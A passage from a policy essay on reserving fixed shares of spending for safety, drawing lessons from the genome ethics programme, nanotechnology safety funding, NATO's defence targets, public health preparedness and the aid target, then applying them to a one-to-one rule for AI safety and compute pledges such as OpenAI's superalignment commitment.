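The other common charge is that people won't criticise a project that pays them. Critics could point to Watson's own remarks. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes his explanation of the programme: "It kept us from being attacked." Lori Andrews, a law professor who succeeded Wexler, recalled him saying he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done". According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that placing the programme inside the genome project ruled out truly independent criticism.

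Francis Collins, who had replaced Watson, vetoed the working group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in February 1996, citing interference with the group's budget and public positions. The sociologist Troy Duster took over temporarily and called the division of money between sequencing and social consequences absurd. "What about 50:50?" he asked, which is the same ratio as "dollar for defence". Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said that it wasn't a free-standing commission and that its autonomy had limits.

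Collins and an Energy Department official then ordered an outside review. It found that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body, and recommended moving policy work to a new committee under the health secretary. The remaining members resigned. The groups that replaced them inside the genome institute mostly reviewed grants and suggested research priorities. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins was removing a troublesome committee or sensibly moving policy work to a higher level, where the health secretary did set up a committee on genetic testing in 1998.

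Dolan works at a centre that the genome institute funds, but the article still argues that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy. This is slight evidence against the charge, because it shows that the money doesn't silence everyone. The money may have more influence on which questions people study. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses among the grants, and Dolan and colleagues suspect that the institute favours work that helps genetics reach the clinic. Some of that work, such as studies that help recruit volunteers for genetic research, might be closer to development than to protection.

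### Nanotechnology safety research

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 billionths of a metre, where materials can behave in unusual ways. For example, silver particles of this size kill bacteria in socks, but studies found that they also wash out in the laundry, and silver is toxic to fish.

The National Nanotechnology Initiative has no money of its own. Each agency decides what to fund, and the White House adds up the amounts. The table's figures up to 2010 come from *Nanotechnology* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The later figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). They cover a category now called "responsible development", so they are only roughly comparable with the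 earlier figures.

| Fiscal year | Reported safety spending, $ million | Share of the initiative |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37.7 | 3% |
| 2007 | 48.3 | 3% |
| 2008 | 67.9 | 4% |
| 2009, without stimulus money | 74.5 | 4% |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 5% |
| 2024 | 53.9 | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimate | 49.1 | 2.3% |
| 2026, White House proposal | 15.5 | 1.1% |

The totals slightly overstate even the early growth, because they left out two regulators, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, until 2009. These agencies account for $7.8 million of the 2010 figure, although the FDA had been running safety projects out of its operating budget since 2004.

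The campaign for a larger share peaked in the spring of 2008. Andrew Maynard, the chief science adviser to a nanotechnology project at the Wilson Center in Washington, asked Congress to reserve at least 10 per cent of the federal nanotechnology research budget, or about $150 million a year (Maynard, 2008, *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*). At least $50 million would go to urgent questions from regulators and industry, an amount he had worked out from a list of short-term research needs. The rest would pay for more exploratory work. The 10 per cent figure was therefore better supported than the one-third share for AI, though the estimate of needs covered only a third of the money.

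Bart Gordon, who chaired the House science committee, threatened to make 10 per cent compulsory. Physics Today's *Lawmakers fret over health, safety impacts of nanotechnology* (2008) reports that the White House opposed the requirement and that the committee approved its bill in May without it. Environmental Defense Fund's *House Amends Nano Law to Strengthen Focus on Health, Environmental Risks* (2008) reports that the House passed the bill by 407 votes to 6. The bill never became law.

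Floyd Kvamme, a venture capitalist who co-chaired the president's science advisory council, led the opposition to a fixed share. He called it arbitrary and said nobody could neatly separate safety projects from the rest. He also expected the safety share to keep rising without a mandate, as companies took over more of the applied research and government turned to regulation.

The figures supported Kvamme for two years but not afterwards. By 2025 reported safety spending was 46 per cent below its 2010 level, before adjusting for inflation, while the whole initiative had grown from $1.9 billion to $2.1 billion. For 2026 the White House proposed cutting the initiative by about a third and safety spending by about two thirds. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies risks to workers, would drop from $8 million to nothing. A 5 per cent floor like the genome institute's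 would have required $106 million in 2025, more than twice what the agencies expected to spend on safety.

The need for safety research is unlikely to have halved between 2016 and 2024. The share of the initiative's money going to applications rose from under 24 per cent to over 38 per cent in that time, and the FDA is seeing more medical products that use nanotechnology. The agencies may still have needed less safety research if the early work answered the most pressing questions.

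It is harder to say what the money bought. In 2010 the projects most often studied carbon nanotubes, silver and titanium dioxide, and some animal studies had linked certain nanotubes to lung damage. Two agencies developed guidelines for people who work with these materials. But the initiative had set no targets for measuring progress, which GAO criticised in 2012. Of the 97 genuine safety projects that GAO identified for 2006, none was mainly about the general public's exposure to nanomaterials from factories and products, although shops were soon selling more than 600 products containing them. About half of those products came under the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose work on nanotechnology in 2007 consisted of a $20,000 literature review.

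### What the auditors found

Senators asked for an audit because they couldn't tell how much the agencies were spending on safety. For GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), auditors read the abstracts or applications for all 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research in 2006, and discussed the doubtful ones with officials. The auditors decided that 22 projects, worth about $7 million of the $37 million total, were not mainly about risk. Many of these used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect dangerous chemicals, which is useful but doesn't show whether nanoparticles are safe.

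Twenty of the 22 mislabelled projects belonged to the National Science Foundation. The auditors traced most of the mislabelling to 2004, when the initiative abolished its category for environmental improvement and officials moved the remaining projects to the closest heading, safety. Officials also had no instructions for dividing a project between two headings.

The audit also found relevant work that the total left out. For instance, NIH research on delivering drugs with nanoparticles shows how the particles behave in the body, but its main purpose is medical. The safety share for 2006 could be from 1 to 5 per cent, depending on what counts as safety research.

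| What counts as safety research in 2006 | $ million | Share of $1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Highly relevant projects on the official list (Maynard) | 12.8 | 1.0% |
| Highly relevant projects found in a wider search (Maynard) | 20.4 | 1.6% |
| Reported total without the mislabelled projects (GAO) | 31.2 | 2.4% |
| Reported total | 37.7 | 2.9% |
| All 246 projects on the official list | 68 | 5.2% |

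The White House science office replied that reasonable people could classify the projects differently and that more detailed guidance wouldn't improve coordination. It agreed only to discuss the matter with the agencies. When GAO repeated the exercise for 2010, it had doubts about 43 of 236 projects, or 18 per cent, the same proportion as before. There was still no detailed guidance. NSF officials said they reported any project with some relevance to safety, whatever its main purpose.

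### Drafting a reserved share

The contrast between the two programmes is a reason to put the share in a statute. One case on each side isn't much evidence, and the programmes differ in other ways, but the genome share was still above 5 per cent almost thirty years after Congress set it. The exception for years with too few good proposals is also worth copying, because it avoids forcing money into weak projects and a director who wants to use it has to explain the shortage to Congress.

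A statute can protect the amount of money reserved without protecting the independence of the people who spend it. Collins ran the main genome programme and also had final authority over the ethics programme. In nanotechnology, each agency controlled its own money, so the best-funded science agencies did most of the safety research while the product regulators had almost no money for it. Maynard proposed a coordinator with the authority to move funds between agencies. GAO thought that central control would be difficult to fit into the American budget system, and the officials it interviewed were happy with the existing arrangement.

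An alternative is to use a separate body. In 1992 a House committee suggested paying for an advisory commission out of the genome programme's ethics grants, and *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance* proposes an independent 5 per cent share for research on altering the climate. However, outsiders may learn about a new method only when it is published. A drafter could give the outside body control of the grants and a legal right to see the main programme's plans and data.

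Neither reserved share came with any power over the main programme. If researchers published a warning, the sequencing or nanomaterials work could carry on as before. The nanotechnology safety working group brought regulators and researchers together early, which officials said made the research more useful to regulators, but the group couldn't set anyone's priorities. A modest remedy would be to require the head of the main programme to reply publicly to each recommendation within, say, 90 days. The rule should also name and fund people to turn findings into proposals, since academics often won't do this themselves.

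Project labels need more attention under a one-to-one rule than either programme gave them. The nanotechnology agencies misclassified almost a fifth of their projects even though they had no required share to meet. A binding ratio gives agencies a reason to mislabel projects on purpose. Suppose a ministry spends $600 million on development and $400 million on protection. To comply honestly, it must find another $200 million for protection. But if it relabels $100 million of development as protection, both totals become $500 million and it complies without any extra spending.

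Publishing each project's cost and relevance, as Maynard asked in 2008, would make relabelling harder. GAO's first audit took about eight months and covered three questions, so checking the labels is manageable. But GAO had no power to impose financial penalties on the agencies based on its findings. If an auditor rejects the relabelled $100 million in the example, the ministry should owe the full $200 million the following year, on top of that year's protection spending.

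## Keeping a spending target over many years

A one-to-one rule would have to survive changes of government, recessions and long periods in which nothing went wrong. The genome programme's reserved share survived all of these, but it applied to only one institute. Governments have also set themselves spending targets, which are promises to spend a given amount or percentage regardless of the results. The best-documented is the defence spending target that NATO members have had since 2006.

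### From 2 per cent to 5 per cent

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 that each ally should spend at least 2 per cent of GDP on defence, mainly because the United States was paying much more than the others. Heads of government repeated the promise at a summit in Wales in September 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea. They also agreed that at least 20 per cent of defence spending should go to major equipment, including the research behind it.

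At The Hague in June 2025 the allies raised their target from 2 to 5 per cent, to be reached by 2035, though Spain negotiated an exemption. NATO (2026) divides this into at least 3.5 per cent for core defence and up to 1.5 per cent for wider security, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the arms industry. The pledge requires each ally to submit annual plans (NATO, 2025), which the Wales agreement did not. The allies will review the target in 2029.

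The table shows how many allies met the old target. It excludes Iceland, which has no armed forces. The figures up to 2024 come from the spending tables in NATO (2025), and the last two rows come mainly from ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), a briefing by an Estonian think tank.

| Year | Allies at 2 per cent or more | Allies with armed forces | Europe and Canada together, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
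| 2014 | 3 | 27 | 1.40% |
| 2015 | 4 | 27 | 1.40% |
| 2016 | 4 | 27 | 1.41% |
| 2017 | 3 | 28 | 1.45% |
| 2018 | 5 | 28 | 1.48% |
| 2019 | 6 | 28 | 1.51% |
| 2020 | 8 | 29 | 1.69% |
| 2021 | 6 | 29 | 1.63% |
| 2022 | 7 | 29 | 1.63% |
| 2023 | 10 | 30 | 1.74% |
| 2024 | 18 | 31 | 1.99% |
| 2025, revised | 28 | 31 | about 2.3% |
| 2026, expected | 30 | 31 | 2.53% |

These counts are provisional, because final accounts later replace estimates and statisticians revise GDP. Fox Business' *Which NATO countries are meeting the 2% defense spending commitment?* lists 23 allies as meeting the target in 2024, which was NATO's figure at the time, but a year later NATO's own table showed only 18. NATO first reported that every ally had reached 2 per cent in 2025, but three had not.

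Part of the 2020 rise in defence spending as a share of GDP came from falling GDP. France's real defence spending rose by about 1 per cent that year, but the pandemic shrank its economy, so the share went from 1.82 to 1.99 per cent. A matching ratio has the same weakness, since a ministry can improve it by cutting development spending instead of spending more on protection.

### The target or the threat

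Spending rose after 2014, but the Wales pledge and the annexation of Crimea came in the same year, so timing alone can't separate them. The years before are more informative. From 2006 to 2014 the allies had a target and no new Russian threat that most of them took seriously, and at the end of it only the United States, Britain and Greece met the target. (The financial crisis didn't help.)

The later years also suggest that the threat from Russia drove spending more than the target did. According to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), spending by the European allies and Canada rose 33 per cent in real terms between 2014 and 2022, and another 54 per cent between 2022 and 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Annual growth went from under 4 per cent in the first period to more than 15 per cent in the second, although the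 target was the same for nearly the whole time. The biggest increases were also in countries close to Russia. Lithuania's spending in 2025 was more than six times its 2014 level, while France's had grown by 28 per cent.

But a threat can't easily explain why so many allies spend almost the same share of GDP on defence. In NATO's June 2025 estimates for that year, 16 of the 30 allies with a figure were between 2.00 and 2.06 per cent, and six were at exactly 2.00. Portugal, Luxembourg and North Macedonia do not face the same danger, and would hardly have chosen the same share without a target. Several allies got there with one large increase. Luxembourg planned to raise its spending by 69 per cent in 2025, Belgium by 57 per cent and Spain by 43 per cent, three years after the invasion of Ukraine.

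By 2025, pressure from Washington had increased. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said the allies would never have agreed to 5 per cent without President Trump, according to Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035*. Before the summit, Rutte had pressed the slower countries, warning that they risked Trump's anger. In June 2026 the American defence secretary went further and said that American contributions to NATO's common funds would depend on other allies meeting their targets.

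I think the leading countries raised their spending because of Russia, while the laggards raised theirs because of the target and American pressure. The target alone did very little for eight years. Once a powerful ally was angry, though, the laggards knew from the target how much would be enough, and many of them spent that and no more.

### What allies may count

NATO's agreed definition of defence spending includes pensions for retired soldiers and civilian defence staff in the core target but excludes civil defence, even though civil defence protects the public directly.

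In 2015 Britain began counting more of the items that NATO's definition of defence spending allows. Under its old method, it was on course to spend £36.8 billion in 2015–16, or 1.97 per cent of GDP, just short of the 2 per cent target. The added items raised the total to £39 billion, or 2.08 per cent. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Shifting the goalposts?* (2016) lists them, using estimates by Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services Institute: about £820 million of war pensions, £400 million for United Nations peacekeeping, perhaps £200 million of pensions for retired civilian staff, and much of the ministry's own income. A NATO official told the committee that Britain was entitled to count all of them. The committee agreed, but concluded that Britain would have missed the target without the change.

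The defence budget was due to grow by 0.5 per cent a year and the economy by about 2.4 per cent, so even under the new counting method, defence spending would have fallen to 1.85 per cent of GDP by 2020–21. Chalmers expected the government to fill the gap partly by also counting spending on the intelligence agencies. He told the committee that the 2 per cent promise mattered less than the promise of real growth every year, which moved defence into the group of departments protected from cuts. The previous review, in 2010, had cut its budget by about 8 per cent.

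The Czech government reported defence spending of 2.01 per cent of GDP for 2025, but NATO recognised only 1.85 per cent, according to Radio Prague International's *Czechia set to miss NATO’s 2% defense spending target* (2026). Albania and Slovenia also fell short of the 2 per cent target after NATO reviewed the figures, in part because countries had counted ineligible spending, as Nieuws.nl's *Minstens drie NAVO-landen staken toch te weinig in defensie* (2026) reports. For 2026, a new Czech government classed more infrastructure as defence, chiefly the completion of a motorway to the Polish border. European Pravda's *Why Czechia wants to cut defence spending* (2026) puts the Czech figure at 1.8 per cent without such projects. The Czech budget watchdog had warned that NATO might not accept the roads as defence spending, according to Arab News' *US NATO envoy says allies must ‘pull weight’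 after Czech defense cut*.

It is unclear whether Czechia will reach 2 per cent in 2026. Nieuws.nl's *NAVO-uitgaven 2026* (2026) reports that Czechia and Albania raised their spending under heavy pressure before the Ankara summit in July, and that NATO expected both to just exceed 2 per cent. But the Czech prime minister has cited a NATO estimate of 1.78 per cent for the year.

The new 1.5 per cent category will be harder to police because it is so broad. In NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), five allies are on course to meet the 3.5 per cent target in 2026 and 17 are on course to meet the 1.5 per cent one, nine years early. Some of that may be real work on resilience, but much of it is probably existing spending that governments have relabelled. ICDS points out that the official spending figures leave this category out, so outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. Italy tried to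 include a €13.5 billion suspension bridge, according to Oman Observer's *A new framework for financing global security*. By November 2026 Italian officials were claiming a total of 2.8 per cent of GDP for defence and domestic security, but Kington (2026), in *Buried in Italy’s budget, officials see Rome meeting NATO spending target*, could not find that total in the defence budget.

NATO's experience supports having an outsider decide what counts under a matching rule. It also suggests checking actual spending as well as plans, since the final accounts revealed shortfalls in Czechia, Albania and Slovenia.

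### Spending and security

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, objects to spending targets altogether because they measure what a government spends rather than the protection it gets. Military strength builds up over decades, but a target counts spending one year at a time. A country that bought good equipment for 20 years and then paused therefore looks weaker than one that has just started buying. The percentage doesn't show whether the money fills a real gap or goes on overpriced equipment, and a sudden increase in spending makes overpricing more likely. The same sum can also buy less protection over time, as in missile defence.

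The Oman Observer article adds that a target set as a share of GDP reflects what a country can afford, not what it needs. An economic boom raises the target even if the enemy has just disarmed. A dollar-for-dollar rule instead ties spending on protection to spending on new technology, which tracks the danger somewhat better, though still only roughly.

I think all of this is correct, but the target can still be defended. NATO has a measure closer to output, a list of forces for each ally to provide, but those lists are classified. SIPRI complains that parliaments therefore can't tell whether budgets match needs, and for the same reason voters and journalists can't tell which allies are shirking. Spending figures are public, so anyone can see that Slovenia is at 1.6 per cent. A finance minister can argue for months about whether an air defence battery is necessary, but will find it harder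 to argue with a published table that shows the country in last place.

There is also some evidence that adding a second crude target can correct some of the problems caused by the first. Under the 2 per cent target alone, an ally could comply by raising salaries and pensions. The rule that at least 20 per cent of defence spending should go to equipment made that harder, and on CSIS's figures the average equipment share rose from 13 per cent in 2014 to nearly 32 per cent in 2025. The war in Ukraine would have pushed the share up anyway. Equipment spending is also an imperfect measure of security, but it is a better one than spending on pensions.

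So the criticism is a good reason to publish results alongside the spending figure, such as how many days a health agency took to detect its last outbreak. The case for dropping the spending figure is weaker, at least until results are as easy to check as spending.

### Panic and neglect in public health

Public health has no threat that stays in view for years the way Russia does. Specialists describe its funding as a cycle of panic and neglect, in which an outbreak brings emergency money that goes away once the outbreak ends.

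In the United States, funding for health emergencies has tended to rise after a crisis and then fall. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million for emergency preparedness in 2002. By 2019 the same grant was $675 million, about half as much after inflation. In December 2014 Congress responded to Ebola with a $5.4 billion emergency package, part of which paid for disease surveillance abroad over five years. In early 2018, two years before Covid, that money was running out, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was preparing to scale back in 39 of the 49 countries where it had been working.

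The cycle has since repeated. In March 2025 the American health department moved to cancel about $11.4 billion of grants left over from Covid, though courts blocked the cancellations in states that sued. In August it began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The government could defend the first cut on the grounds that the pandemic was over, but health departments had been using some of the money to rebuild laboratories and data systems they would need in the next pandemic.

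The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2022 that Covid would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. In the same year, the World Bank and the World Health Organization put the cost of adequate preparedness, in poorer countries and internationally, at about $31 billion a year. The estimated loss from Covid equals more than 400 years of that spending. If a pandemic of this size comes once in 50 years, the average loss is $276 billion a year, and preparedness spending would break even by reducing that loss by 11 per cent.

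The imbalance looks even greater in the United States. Its main federal preparedness budgets, which fund grants to states and hospitals, the development and purchase of countermeasures, and the national stockpile, came to roughly $3.9 billion in 2024. On the same once-in-50-years assumption, the $13 trillion value placed earlier on American Covid deaths averages $260 billion a year, so this spending pays for itself if it lowers the toll by 1.5 per cent. This supports keeping the present budget. The case for doubling it is weaker, because nobody knows how much the next $3.9 billion would do.

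### Two attempts to fix the money in advance

Congress has twice tried to break the cycle by committing money years ahead. The Prevention and Public Health Fund, part of the 2010 health care law, was meant to pay for prevention, from vaccination to anti-smoking campaigns. The law set the payments at $500 million in 2010, rising each year to $2 billion in 2015 and staying there. No further vote was needed, which was supposed to protect the fund from the yearly budget fight.

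The US Prevention and Public Health Fund was originally scheduled to receive $15 billion in its first ten years, but it received about $9 billion. In 2012 Congress cut $6.25 billion from the fund's next nine years, mainly to avoid a cut in doctors' fees under Medicare. In 2013 the Obama administration, whose own law had created the fund, used about $454 million of it to help set up the new health insurance marketplaces. A 2016 law took another $3.5 billion to help pay for medical research and other programmes.

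This is partly because American budget rules count cancelling payments already scheduled by law as a saving, which Congress can use to pay for something else. A large sum promised for future years therefore becomes an obvious source of money whenever a popular bill needs funding. The genome ethics share never had this problem, because cutting it would only have moved money within one institute, and nobody outside would have gained.

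Some of the $9 billion paid to launch a national advertising campaign in which former smokers describe their illnesses. The CDC estimates that the campaign led about a million people to quit between 2012 and 2018. The fund also supplies more than $400 million a year for state vaccination programmes. But Congress previously paid for those programmes from the ordinary budget, so a good part of the fund replaced existing spending, and it did more to maintain services than to expand them.

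Project BioShield had a narrower purpose and did better. Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for anthrax or smallpox, because the only likely customer was a government that might later decide not to buy them. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years to guarantee a market. The health department could sign a contract for a product years before regulators approved it, and paid when the company delivered.

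The first big contract went to VaxGen, a small company that won $877.5 million in 2004 to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen ran into trouble with its product and lost the contract two years later. The government lost little money because it had agreed to pay on delivery, but it lost two years. Small firms couldn't survive the long gap between early research and delivery on a promise of payment alone, so in 2006 Congress created an agency, BARDA, to fund the stages in between.

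Congress also diverted money from BioShield's reserve. Roughly $3.3 billion went on countermeasures, and most of the rest went to research and pandemic flu. Even so, the programme added around a dozen products to the stockpile, including anthrax antitoxins and a safer smallpox vaccine. Most of these products would probably not exist without a guaranteed buyer. When the ten years ended, Congress went back to deciding the amount each year, and gave $255 million for 2014, less than half the original yearly average. It has since raised the yearly amount to more than $800 million, but companies can no longer plan on ten years of funding.

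Protection bought under a spending target can expire before it is needed, as happened with the US supply of smallpox vaccine. By 2019, regulators had approved the vaccine for both smallpox and mpox, a related disease. BioShield had paid for 20 million doses, but nearly all of them had expired when mpox reached the United States in May 2022, and the country had only about 2,400 usable doses to hand.

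### The aid target

Foreign aid has the oldest target of this kind. In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. *Ghost of 0.7%* (2005), a Center for Global Development paper by Michael Clemens and Todd Moss, found little basis for the figure. It came from early-1960s estimates of how much capital poor countries needed to reach a chosen growth rate, made with a model that few economists now believe. Clemens and Moss applied essentially the same method to modern data and got 0.01 per cent of rich countries' income for the poorest countries and a negative number for the developing world as a whole, though they did not offer this as the right amount of aid. They also found that no government had agreed at the UN to reach 0.7 per cent, although many had promised to move towards it.

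Governments still invoke the target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on aid after more than half a century, but it has mostly failed to determine their budgets. Rich donors together gave 0.33 per cent in 2024, and only four countries reached 0.7. Britain reached it in 2013 and put it into law in 2015, but the law only requires a minister to explain to Parliament if the target is missed. The government cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021 and plans to cut it to 0.3 per cent by 2027 to help pay for its defence spending target.

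The target's weak basis probably did some harm in this case, because it gave opponents an easy argument and left supporters with no calculation to defend it. NATO's 2 per cent target was no better derived, yet it survived, so a poorly justified target can still last. This is only limited reassurance for people proposing a third or a half for AI safety.

### Which features made targets last

Laws help governments keep a spending target, but only to a limited extent. NATO's 2025 tables mark ten allies with a national law or political agreement to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence. All ten met the target in 2024, compared with eight of the other 21, though Czechia, one of the ten, missed it a year later. Most of the ten are near Russia and would have spent more anyway, and some may have passed the law when their spending was already rising towards the target. Laws also failed to protect the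 Prevention Fund and British aid from cuts. They seem to hold when breaking them frees no money for anyone else, as with the genome share, or when an outsider checks compliance.

Peer pressure works only when one of the peers can penalise those who fall short. Aid donors publish comparable figures every year and have felt free to ignore them. NATO members below their spending target had done much the same until the United States, which guaranteed their defence, threatened to stop. No government can currently make a similar threat over AI or pandemics, so a matching rule would need some other penalty, or a source of money that legislators don't vote on each year, such as a levy on each dose of vaccine.

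A visible threat did more than anything else to sustain spending. It is the one feature that drafters can't write into a rule, but they can secure several years of funding while the threat lasts. BioShield followed the anthrax letters by less than three years, and its ten-year reserve was still paying for vaccines long after most voters had forgotten the letters. The Ebola money also covered several years, but it had an end date and no funding to follow it. A multi-year commitment should come up for renewal two or three years before it expires, while the laboratories it pays for still have their staff, and it should include the cost of replacing what goes out of date.

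## Deciding who pays and how the rule is enforced

The money for a matching rule can come from the companies, their customers or taxpayers. Making the companies pay looks cheapest to a finance ministry, but it makes development much more expensive.

### The tax hidden in a one-to-one rule

A company that must spend $1 on protection for every $1 of development pays $2 in total. This works like a 100 per cent tax on development, except that the company spends the tax itself and may get some of it back. If each dollar of safety work saves the company 20 cents in lawsuits and lost customers, the effective rate is 80 per cent. The tax falls to 50 per cent if safety must receive one-third of the combined spending, and to 25 per cent if it must receive one-fifth.

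If a company spends its entire $10 billion budget on development and cannot increase that budget, the rule would require it to cut development to $5 billion and spend the other $5 billion on protection.

But a lab that thinks it is racing for an enormous market might raise more money and carry on almost as before. Economists describe this with an elasticity, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. A one-to-one rule doubles the price, so if *e* is constant the company's development spending becomes, in billions of dollars,

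10 × 2^(−*e*).

| How demand for development responds | *e* | Development, $ billion | Protection, $ billion | Total, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Barely | 0.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 18.7 |
| Moderately | 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Total stays fixed | 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Strongly | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

If demand barely responds to price, the rule hardly slows development but raises a huge amount for protection. If demand responds strongly, development falls by three quarters and protection gets only $2.5 billion. People who want the rule to slow AI down should hope for the opposite value of *e* from people who want it to pay for safety. Nobody appears to have measured *e* for AI research. American spending on AI computing grew almost sixfold between 2023 and 2025, so investors are eager, but we can't tell from this how they would respond if the price doubled.

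Halving the money probably wouldn't halve progress. Gan uses a model in which the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so half the compute gives about 71 per cent of the pace. At that steady pace, 12 months of work would take 17. The square root is an assumption of the model rather than a measured result, but some diminishing returns seem likely.

The rule is less effective if it covers only domestic spending. Suppose the company with a fixed $10 billion moves $6 billion of development spending to a foreign subsidiary that the rule doesn't reach, and splits the remaining $4 billion equally at home. It then spends $8 billion on development instead of $5 billion, and only $2 billion on protection, so its matching ratio is 0.25. A large country could prevent this by applying the duty to the worldwide development spending of any company that sells there. If a small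 country tried it, companies might stop selling to its citizens.

Foreign rivals are harder to cover, because their own governments may not impose the rule and they may not sell in the country that does. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned in a 2026 report that purely domestic enforcement may put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones, and estimated the American lead at about eight months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts it at four to eight. If Chinese research kept its pace while American research fell to 71 per cent, the lead would shrink by about 3.5 months a year. An eight-month lead would last a little over two years, and a four-month lead about 14 months. It might last longer in practice, because Chinese labs learn a lot from American models and methods and so would probably slow down too. The AI Futures Project estimates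 that China would need about a year to catch up even if American research stopped. The leading country can therefore keep a one-sided rule for a while, but it would need an agreement with its main rival before the lead ran out.

### Voluntary pledges

A pledge requires no law. The company that makes it pays out of profits or passes the cost to customers, but it can also stop honouring the pledge. OpenAI's 2023 pledge is the best-known example in AI, and its wording caused trouble from the start.

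On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. The company promised that, over four years, it would put "20% of the compute we've secured to date" into this work.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. About six people familiar with the team's work said that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary compute budget. Managers reviewed that budget every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. By the time of the report, Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and OpenAI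 had disbanded the team of about 25 after less than 11 months and reassigned its members.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to the story, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. On either account, the team's budget depended on Sutskever's standing in the company, which a pledge is supposed to prevent.

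The wording also gave OpenAI several ways to argue that it hadn't broken the promise. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained whether 20 per cent meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. The four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI had also said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work elsewhere in the company towards the promise.

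The pledge was also measured against a fixed base, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units, and that the company's supply then grew as fast as American spending on AI computing, to almost 600 units by 2025. Twenty units a year would then be a little over 3 per cent of its compute, and five units a year less than 1 per cent. OpenAI could have kept its promise while devoting only a tiny share of its compute to the promised work. A pledge of 20 per cent of all the compute used each quarter, certified by an outside auditor, would have revealed a shortfall by the autumn of 2023.

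No AI company appears to have a current spending pledge that an outsider could check in this way. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the newest promises, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The plan has four points and focuses on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. An audit of controls can show whether a company monitors its models, but not what share of its budget goes on safety.

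Promises about conduct have also weakened. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades, and its highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, according to the index's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Pledges may be a useful way to test how to count safety spending, but a government shouldn't rely on them for the money.

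### Conditions on grants and contracts

A government can refuse to fund or buy from anyone who doesn't match. It needs no new tax to do this, and it already has auditors who check how recipients spend public money. But the taxpayer often ends up paying. A university with a $1 million grant and no other income can match only by splitting the grant between technology and protection, and a contractor can add the cost of matching to its price.

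The condition also applies only to those who take the money. Suppose a company has a fixed development budget of $10 billion, and the government offers it a contract that would earn $200 million in profit if it matches all its development spending with equal spending on protection. Accepting would move $5 billion out of development, so the company would almost certainly decline. If the condition covered only the work under the contract, the company would probably accept, but the rule would not cover most of its development.

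Contracts may work better for buying specific kinds of protection than for enforcing a spending ratio. The Institute for Progress wants the American government's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to sign contracts with frontier labs for priority safety and security work. One of its examples is a subsidy for alignment teams' compute, which OpenAI's team lacked. Taxpayers would fund the work, but the government could stop payments if a lab used the compute for something else.

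### A legal minimum for companies

A law can bind every developer in the country, so no company falls behind a domestic rival by complying. Shareholders or customers bear the cost, or research slows, depending on what each company cuts.

Most of the detailed thinking concerns compute. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 25 per cent of their compute for safety research and 70 per cent for serving outside customers. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, so safety would get at least five times as much, well beyond dollar for dollar. The group is most confident in a rule this strict for the point when AI can do all of a company's software engineering. For now, it recommends a trial with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent.

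To discourage relabelling, the group would require companies to publish the code and results from the compute they counted as safety research, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this compute for product research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The idea is clever because auditors would only need to check that the work is public, without judging whether it is really about safety. The group admits that companies would be reluctant to run safety experiments on their newest models if that meant revealing the methods behind them.

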